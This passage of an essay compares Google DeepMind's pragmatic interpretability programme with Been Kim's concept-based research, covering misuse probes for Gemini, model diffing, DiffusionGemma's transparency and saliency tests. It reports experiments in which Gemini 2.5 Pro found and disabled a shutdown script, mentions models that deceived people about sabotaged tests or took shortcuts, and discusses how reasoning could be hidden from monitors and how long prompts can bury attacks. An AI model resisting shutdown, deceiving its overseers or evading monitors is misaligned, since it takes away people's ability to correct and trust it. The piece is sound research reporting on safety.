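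The team's second rule is to try simple methods first: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering (adding or removing a direction). Researchers should invent something new only when these fail. The team admits that it used to favour fancy techniques because they were more satisfying, and that it wrongly thought looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous. It now works anywhere in this table except the bottom right:

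| | To understand the model | For some other purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Using its internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as the Chinchilla study | Probes that catch misuse, steering |
| Without its internals | Reading its written reasoning | Ordinary machine learning |

A third rule limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks, after which researchers should find a proxy task that confirms their insight or consider moving on. The Sonnet work fits this part of the argument poorly because it did not begin with a proxy task. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic started by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he values objective tasks as a final check but doesn't find them much help along the way. Another of his projects involved a month or two of work on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before it yielded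 a useful direction in the activations.

Nanda and his co-authors reply that Lindsey has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so he is likely to find something wherever he looks. That is a sensible reason for outsiders to set stricter limits, but a weaker one for Google DeepMind, which has early access to Gemini.

### The case for full understanding

A few days later Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message reveals a little, and the programmer may draw the wrong conclusion from them. A debugger, by contrast, shows the programmer at once which assumptions were mistaken. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanism would help in the same way when two explanations, such as scheming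 and honest error, predict the same behaviour.

His second argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why the method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations of its features and see whether the model still performs well. They can also test a proposed circuit by scrambling everything they assume is irrelevant to it. The strictest versions of these tests give every existing method a score of zero, so there is plenty of room to measure progress.

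He also points to progress on circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model picks out the right name in a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and they left out the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models with very few connections, and they have not yet shown that the approach works on existing models. His next target is a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from 2018. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

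A reader of Gao's post shared Nanda's worry about training models against interpretability tools and argued that deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would let developers fix the cause of a problem.

Nanda's team had already answered much of this. It expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, and it thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it prefers work that will be useful soon. It also doubts that anyone can predict which basic findings will carry over to a different kind of system. It would welcome a complicated method from the ambitious programme if the method did better on a real task, but it rejects reconstruction error as the measure.

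One commenter on Gao's post questioned the goal of full understanding, arguing that a model absorbs so much of the world's detail that no person could hold a full explanation of it in mind. They added that answering even one question about the model with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in it invalidates the answer. The commenter saw little difference between the ambitious and pragmatic sides if the ambitious side settles for less than certainty.

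That objection works against complete understanding, but not against Gao's comparison with debugging, which needs only a better explanation than behaviour provides. A critic of the pragmatic post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and this point is also hard to answer. The team accepts that curiosity-driven research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to fund. Their claim is about the next researcher to join the field, who they think will probably be drawn to basic science anyway.

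### Catching misuse in Gemini

The clearest product of the new approach is a set of probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble questions that security staff and programmers routinely ask.

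Google could have another language model read every request, but that might double the cost of running Gemini. A probe uses activations that Gemini computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide one harmful request in a large amount of harmless code. A standard linear probe scores each token and takes the average. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and all the others score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as without the request.

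Taking the highest score instead of the average would find the buried request, but a million harmless tokens offer a million chances for something to score high by accident. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for a compromise. Their chosen probe passes each token's activation through a small neural network, which produces a harm score v and a weight α. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

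score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), where each sum covers the ten tokens ending at t

In the example above, a run of ten harmful tokens averages 10 however long the prompt is, and one stray token in a harmless run counts for less than it would alone. The probe makes ten such calculations side by side, with different weights. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall weighted error |
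|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe (weighted average of all tokens) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Chosen probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The chosen probe performed nearly as well after training only on shorter text.

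The last column shows a weighted error, not the share of prompts that a classifier gets wrong. In choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all of Gemini's users are harmless. The chosen probe still missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14 and 21 per cent respectively. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their probe outperformed every language model, but in their results its error was 2.50 per cent, higher than Flash's or Pro's.

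Probes and language models work better together. The system lets through prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to Flash. When about 8 per cent of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Another setting beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that none of this does much against attackers who keep adapting to the defence.

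The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best was about as good as the probe that people had designed. Using the same system to write jailbreaks showed, on a small scale, how a proxy task can go wrong. The scoring counted no response as a successful attack, so AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the team had to change the metric.

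### Why a model resisted shutdown

The shutdown investigation that Nanda described to Wiblin used only the simplest methods. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems at a computer's command line and requested a new one after each. Partway through, it learned that its next request would lead to a shutdown. It sometimes found and disabled the script responsible, even when its instructions included "please let us shut you down".

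*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed the model's resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions, because the resistance ended once the prompt put shutdown first. In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed instead that the model does treat staying on as useful for many goals, but not as a strong enough reason to override a clear order. Someone replied that the results fit a narrower account, in which the model protects itself only because shutdown would interrupt its current task. Both accounts predict that a clear order will end the resistance, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Researchers could learn more by shutting down a model that has no work left to finish.

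Later evidence partly supports the team. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and finds that resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. But models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. Ambiguous wording doesn't explain that difference. Palisade also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the team's clearer wording. Nanda and his co-authors could not examine those models, but speculate that a model trained heavily on coding may treat the script as a puzzle.

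The investigation became a template for what the team calls model forensics, which means determining whether a model's suspicious act came from bad intent or a mistake. Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a security hole in important monitoring code. A company would respond very differently to a confused model and a scheming one. *Why did my model do that?* applies the approach to models that reported wrongdoing, deceived people about sabotaged tests or cheated by taking shortcuts.

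A 2026 study by Anthropic gives some support to starting with simple methods. Its researchers collected odd behaviours, changed the prompts to find the causes, and recorded the results. They then asked AI agents to predict those results. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. However, the study tested changes to prompts, and a transcript may be less informative about a model that is hiding something. Gao's debugger would be most useful in that case.

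### Finding out how two models differ

Developers often need to know how a change in training has affected a model. They can give the old and new versions the same list of prompts and compare the answers, but a fixed list may miss a difference that appears only in rare situations.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a simple alternative in which an AI agent questions two models, A and B, writing its own prompts as it goes. When it finds a possible difference, it asks more questions to check. It sees the models' answers but not their private reasoning. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair, with a different starting prompt each time, and found interesting differences that people confirmed in spot checks. Sometimes A and B are the same model, in which case any difference the agent reports is a false alarm.

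*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. One uses a language model and doesn't look at the internals of the models being compared, while the other uses a sparse autoencoder. They performed about equally well overall, with different strengths, although one might expect autoencoders to have an advantage when the researcher doesn't know in advance what to look for. This is a better result for autoencoders than the harmful-intent test, but it gives a busy team little reason to prefer them.

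According to Shah and Farquhar, the agents have already helped several projects on how Google trains Gemini to be safe. The agents let researchers quickly see what a new training technique has changed, including any unintended effects.

### Can people still follow a diffusion model?

Much current safety work relies on reading a model's written reasoning, which would become less informative if models did more of their reasoning in activations. In June 2026, Engels, McDougall and colleagues published a study of this risk, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, with the Google DeepMind team that built the model.

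An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, while DiffusionGemma fills a whole block of text at once and then revises all of it over a series of steps. Between steps it passes along lists of numbers as well as draft text. To measure how much computation may be hidden, the researchers used opaque serial depth, the amount of step-by-step computation between one human-readable state and the next. Suppose each pass through a model takes 30 layers. An ordinary model produces a readable token after every pass, so its depth is 30. If a diffusion model makes 20 passes and nobody can read the states between them, its depth is 600.

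By this measure DiffusionGemma's depth was 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. Engels and colleagues then replaced the numbers passed between steps with a few likely tokens, and the model performed as well as before. Most of these tokens matched or resembled nearby words in the final text. About 10 per cent of those in the early blocks did not, and the researchers don't know what some of them were for. If the tokens count as readable, the depth falls to 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

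This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma doesn't need a hidden channel for the tasks in the study. It is less clear that people can follow how the model reaches an answer. The researchers asked it how many perfect squares lie between 400 and 800, with the count given before the list. DiffusionGemma wrote a wrong count, listed the squares, and then went back and corrected the count. Sometimes its predictions made a word almost certain to appear but left its position open, spreading the word's probability over several neighbouring positions.

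Engels and colleagues call the first kind of understanding variable transparency and the second algorithmic transparency. They conclude that DiffusionGemma is about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 but that its algorithms are harder to understand. The team's priority was to learn whether monitoring would still work, and it found that it did. But the study leaves unexplained how the model computes its answers, which is what the ambitious programme aims to understand. Engels and colleagues leave 24 open problems for others and hope developers will run similar checks on any new design that reasons less in words.

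### Another set of autoencoders

On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after announcing its change of direction, the team released Gemma Scope 2. It covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions tuned for chat. Google DeepMind reports that it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total for the release.

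The collection includes transcoders as well as sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one part of the model from that part's input, so researchers can use transcoders to trace a computation from one step to the next. Some transcoders span several layers. The team also used a newer training method to correct some flaws in the first Gemma Scope.

The team put a lot of effort into this release even though it had largely stopped studying autoencoders, which it still thought useful for discovery. Shah and Farquhar say the release was meant to help outside researchers study Gemma 3.

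The rule of trying simple methods first is also a reason to publish such tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that which methods are simple depends on what a researcher already has. Training hundreds of autoencoders to investigate one strange answer would not be worthwhile, but examining the answer with autoencoders that are already trained takes minutes. Gemma Scope 2 therefore makes an expensive method easy enough for a university group to try early.

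### Are safety teams using what researchers found?

In February 2025 Hewitt and colleagues asked why the teams that train models to be safe weren't using high-level concepts of safety, at least alongside better data, if researchers had found such concepts inside models. Less than a year later, Google had probes running in Gemini. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Google DeepMind's safety team also advertised for a subteam to put methods based on model internals into production.

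The probes are good evidence that reading activations has a practical use in safety, but Hewitt and colleagues' challenge was about training, and there it still largely stands. The probes only monitor what users send to a finished model and don't change what Gemini learns. Shah and Farquhar's account of the safety team's published work on training is mostly about data: which examples to fine-tune on, how to filter them, and whether synthetic documents can instil good traits. The diffing agents help with this work, but they do so by asking models questions rather than reading their activations.

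It's also doubtful that the probes found a concept in Gemini. Security experts labelled many of the attacks, and the probes learned to separate them from harmless requests. The plain linear probe, which comes closest to reading a single direction, missed 70 per cent of known jailbreaks even in short prompts. The chosen probe missed only 2 per cent, but it contains a small neural network that may itself do part of the sorting of attacks from harmless requests. Flash, which is given only the text, had a slightly lower overall error. The probe is worth using because it takes little compute, but that isn't much evidence of how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

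A pragmatic researcher could accept all of this, because a monitor that catches attacks is useful even if no one understands the concept behind it. To answer Hewitt and colleagues by their own standard, a company would have to use something found inside a model to shape what the model learns. Casademunt and Juang did this in their experiment, but doing it while training a model that the public uses would be a much stronger answer.

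## How each group tests its work, and what passed between them

Whether Google's probes found a concept in Gemini depends partly on what counts as finding one. Both groups have learned to distrust results that merely look good, but Kim's group learned this from pictures and Nanda's from reconstruction scores, so they now test for different mistakes.

### Checking an explanation against a random network

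Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three kinds of test. In application-grounded tests, experts do their real task with the explanation. In human-grounded tests, people do a simpler version of the task. Functionally-grounded tests need no people. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives diagnosis as an example of an application-grounded test, in which doctors work with the system's help and researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.

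Kim's best-known test of other people's methods, which needs no human subjects, comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, with Kim as last author. They reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network has learned something else, or nothing. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned real diagnoses or random ones, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

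Maps of the plain gradient passed both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed however much of the network was random. Some other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomisation, although the signs no longer matched those in the original map.

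To see why, suppose a row of four pixels has two black pixels (0) followed by two white ones (1). If the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, and the random network's are −0.2, 0.9, −0.7 and 0.5, multiplying each gradient by its pixel's value gives 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.6 for the trained network and 0, 0, −0.7 and 0.5 for the random one. A picture that ignores the signs highlights the two white pixels for both networks. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, made pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

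*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed a modified version of the test. In a picture with one object, almost any map that highlights the object will look right, which may be part of why the original test was so hard to pass. Passing doesn't prove that a method's maps are correct, since nobody has the correct maps to compare them with, so the test is most useful for rejecting methods. Korznikov and colleagues later used the same idea, in a paper with nearly the same title, to compare trained autoencoders with largely random ones.

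### People as the measure

A random network can expose a bad explanation, but it can't show that anyone has understood a good one. In a 2025 paper with Nanda, Kim's group proposes testing understanding by having people predict the model's verdict on new cases. This test applies when the goal is to learn a concept from the model. When the goal is to get the model to do what people want, researchers use what they learned to modify the model, then check whether the new version gives better answers on average without having changed much in other ways.

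Kim and colleagues themselves object that the second test may only measure whether the model improved. Someone with no interest in interpretability might have improved it as much by other means. They answer that a model's help can be added to any other method, but that doesn't show how much the help contributed. To find out, researchers would need to improve the same model without its help and compare the results, which is the sort of baseline Nanda's team now asks for.

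Kim's group has not yet fully met its own standard. The chess study had four learners and no control group, and the neologism study measured models' answers rather than what people learned.

The safety team has its own evidence that researchers should measure people's accuracy rather than how helpful an explanation seems. Shah and Farquhar describe a study in which human raters checked facts in a model's output. Evidence an AI had gathered helped the raters a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, and their accuracy fell. The study came from the team's research on supervising AI systems, not from Nanda's group.

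### From reconstruction to baselines

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team usually scored autoencoders on reconstruction and sparsity. These measures were quick to compute and were functionally-grounded in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, meaning that they involved neither people nor a practical task.

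A year later, Kantamneni and Engels warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss might be a poor proxy for the tasks researchers care about. In their paper with Nanda and Rajamanoharan, they called for rigorous tests of interpretability methods on practical tasks, against strong baselines. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had run such a test on detecting harmful intent, and the result was one reason the team cut back its work on SAEs.

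The Gemini probe study shows how demanding this standard has become. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with earlier probes and with three Gemini models reading the prompts. They also tried eight other instructions for those models, in case poor wording had lowered their performance, and found no significant improvement. Four of the nine test sets were of kinds absent from the probes' training data. They chose the threshold using ordinary harmless prompts without coding, then tested it on ordinary prompts that were all about coding.

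Kramár and colleagues also guarded against luck, since a probe's training starts from random numbers and some starts turn out better than others. Suppose one design gives test errors of 2, 4 and 6 per cent from three starts, and another gives 3 per cent every time. Reporting only the best test result would favour the first design, which is worse on average. They therefore trained each probe from 100 starts, picked one using the validation data and only then looked at its test error. Picking the best start rather than a middling one typically lowered the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while changing the design lowered it by as much as 3.9.

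To compare two designs, they repeatedly resampled the 100 starts and counted how often each design won. Their chosen probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6 per cent of the time, but it beat the best design from AlphaEvolve only 51 per cent of the time. Resampling accounts for luck in training, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative set of test prompts.

### "This direction represents flattery"

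Suppose a researcher averages a chat model's activations over flattering answers, subtracts the average over plain ones, and claims that the resulting direction represents flattery. Each group's past work suggests what evidence it would ask for, though neither has published a checklist for such claims. The numbers in this example are invented.

Kim's group might begin by testing the method on an untrained copy of the model. If the method separates flattering answers from plain ones 94 per cent of the time in the trained model and 92 per cent in the untrained one, it is probably picking up words such as "brilliant", because even an untrained network's activations depend on the words it receives. If the figure for the untrained copy is only 60 per cent, the claim passes this test. The group could then compare the direction's effect with that of random directions, as in TCAV, or prompt the model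 to describe the concept and check the description by plug-in evaluation.

Next, volunteers see 20 new answers and predict which ones will score high along the direction. Half know only that the researcher calls it "flattery", and the other half have studied examples of high and low scores. If the first group gets 17 right, "flattery" describes the direction well. If the first group gets 11 and the second gets 17, people can learn what the direction tracks, but "flattery" is the wrong name. The direction might track any praise, deserved or not.

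Nanda's group would first ask what the direction is for. Say the company wants to find flattering answers in its chat logs, as a proxy task for catching future models that tell people what they want to hear. The group would set the direction against simpler or more obvious methods, and include cases chosen to cause mistakes. These might be the AUROC scores:

| Detector | Answers like the training examples | Deserved praise, long chats, other languages |
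|---|---|---|
| The direction | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on the same activations | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| A language model reading the answer | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Given these results, the team would drop the direction, because logistic regression performs better and costs no more to run. The language model performs better still, if the team can afford it. If the aim were to reduce flattery, the direction would have to reduce it more than an instruction not to flatter does.

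The two groups could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same direction. Kim's group could count it as a success if people learned a lot from it, even if it came last in the table. If a probe with a small neural network inside came first, Nanda's group would use it even if people learned nothing from it.

A detector or a person can learn to read a signal that the model never uses, so neither outcome would quite justify the word "represents". Researchers would also have to change the activation along the direction and see whether the answers became more or less flattering while deserved praise stayed the same. Both groups run such experiments, but neither treats them as the final test of its work.

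The nearest real case is the new word for flattery that Hewitt and colleagues trained. The word's effect on Gemma's answers is strong evidence that the word can control them, but it doesn't show whether or where Gemma represents flattery in its later layers.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers from the concept side have also tested mechanistic ideas. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal, Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun, examined the assumption that to change a fact in a language model, one should first find where the model stores it. Kim and Ghandeharioun were then at Google Research.

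The usual way to find a fact was causal tracing. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the name lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then copy activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If one set of layers brings the probability back to 0.5, it has restored about 54 per cent of what the noise removed:

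(0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.54

The layers that restore the most seem to carry the fact. The editing method ROME changes one layer's weights so that the model gives a new answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layer 6 of 28, which was chosen using such results averaged over many facts.

Hase and colleagues compared the results of tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At layer 6, the correlation between how strongly tracing located a fact there and how well editing there worked was slightly negative, at −0.13, although it should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. In most other layers it was close to zero. Edits to the early and middle layers, where people usually edit, changed many facts that tracing had located elsewhere. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding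 the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

That last comparison is less striking than it looks, because ROME left few failures for tracing to predict. On average, its edits achieved over 96 per cent of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

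They explained that tracing finds where a model carries information as it processes a prompt, while editing depends on where a change will have the most effect. Because information builds up over many layers, an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. They did not conclude that tracing is useless, and they thought interpretability would probably help with editing at some point. They tested only two fairly small models on short factual prompts.

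Nanda later described ROME in similar terms. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, he compared a model's knowledge to a database and said the edit adds loud new records without removing the old one. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model given "I love the Eiffel Tower" followed by a question about Barack Obama's birthplace may answer "Rome". For the same reason, he thinks researchers should call "unlearning" knowledge suppression, because someone with full control of the model can often recover knowledge that seems to be gone. His account fits Hase and colleagues' guess about overriding, but he was drawing on other experiments, so it isn't evidence that their study influenced him.

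### Having a model read its own activations

Ghandeharioun's next study of this kind, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), did not include Kim. It used activation patching to put a model's internal states into words. The researchers copy an activation from one prompt into a second prompt, written to make the model describe it. To learn how a model has interpreted a name, for example, they write a second prompt that lists several other names with short descriptions, followed by a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's activation with the copied one.

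The activation at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first produced a description of Wales as a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 the description was of a royal title, and at layer 6 it was of Diana herself. The model apparently worked backwards through the name, taking in more of it at each layer. A linear probe could not have shown this unless someone had listed all the possible answers beforehand.

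The method needs no training examples, and it was significantly more accurate than a trained probe on six of twelve tasks and worse on one. At naming companies' chief executives, it was right 47.8 per cent of the time and the probe 5 per cent. But the comparison favours the new method. Half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little for training a probe. The probe also had only one guess, while the new method was counted correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of text after patching into any one of the model's layers.

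Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used it to correct mistakes. A model may correctly answer who created Visual Basic Script and who runs Microsoft, but fail when asked who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. The researchers took the activation that probably stood for "Microsoft" and moved it to where the second step would use it. On 46 such questions, accuracy rose from 19.57 to 50 per cent. Telling the model to think step by step gave 35.71 per cent, but it had only 20 tokens to do so. The researchers also knew how each question was built and counted a success if any pair of layers worked. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

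A fluent description can also contain more information than the activation did, because the model keeps computing after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what a model can derive from an activation, some of which may not have been stored there. A safety auditor would need a way to distinguish the stored information from what the model added later.

The study connects the two traditions through its citations, which include TCAV, the Chinchilla study by Lieberum and colleagues, and a paper by Zhang and Nanda. It cites that paper and one by Hase and colleagues as evidence of the limits of patching, then argues that using patching only to locate things is short-sighted. The "open-model surgery" that Kim, Nanda and their co-authors proposed in 2025 is a related idea, but their paper cites neither *Patchscopes* nor the editing study.

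### What the record shows about exchange

Co-authorship is the strongest evidence of exchange between the groups. Nanda wrote the paper on agentic interpretability with Kim, and Tom McGrath wrote both AlphaZero studies with her. McGrath therefore links Kim to DeepMind's earlier interpretability work, but those studies don't show that any method reached Nanda's team through him.

The citations are less balanced. Kim and colleagues cite the safety team's 2025 research plan and Nanda's 2023 work on how a small network learns. Hase and colleagues cite an early mathematical account of transformer circuits that Nanda co-wrote. Kramár and colleagues' paper on Gemini probes doesn't cite TCAV, the saliency tests, the editing study or any other work by Been Kim.

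Both groups also use Gemma models. Hewitt and colleagues trained their new words on a Gemma 3 model that Gemma Scope 2 covers, so a researcher could look up which latents the word for flattery activates. But anyone can download Gemma, and two groups at Google would probably use it without consulting each other. Hewitt and colleagues also used AxBench, which lets mechanistic researchers compare results with theirs.

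The resemblance between probes and concept vectors is harder to interpret. After the disappointment with autoencoders, Nanda's team returned to directions found from labelled examples, which is how Kim's group had found concept vectors since 2017. The mathematics is nearly the same, because TCAV's concept vector points along the weights of a linear probe. TCAV uses that direction to test whether a concept affects a prediction, while a misuse probe uses it to flag a prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues finally chose includes a small neural network, so it no longer corresponds to a single direction.

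A common origin explains this similarity at least as well as influence does. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, published a year before TCAV. They don't cite TCAV, but that doesn't rule out influence. The agentic interpretability paper doesn't cite TCAV either, even though Kim is the first author of both papers.

The two groups' standards of proof have also moved closer together. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for tests on real tasks in 2017, and Nanda's team made such tests central in 2025. On the public evidence, the team reached this similar standard through its own failures. Shah and Farquhar attribute the change of direction to the team's negative results on autoencoders. Nanda co-authored a paper that relies on the 2017 scheme, but it appeared in June 2025, three months after the team published those results.

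Their July 2026 summary of the safety team's work covers autoencoders, probes, proxy tasks and the investigation of suspicious behaviour, but mentions neither the joint paper with Kim nor any of the concept-based work. The omission is better evidence of what the team counts as its own research than of who talks to whom, since Nanda had described his part in the joint paper as mostly wording and framing. The acknowledgements also suggest some distance. Kramár and colleagues thank 29 people by name, none of them co-authors on Kim's recent papers, and the only person Kim, Nanda and their co-authors thank is Robert Geirhos, who works with Kim.
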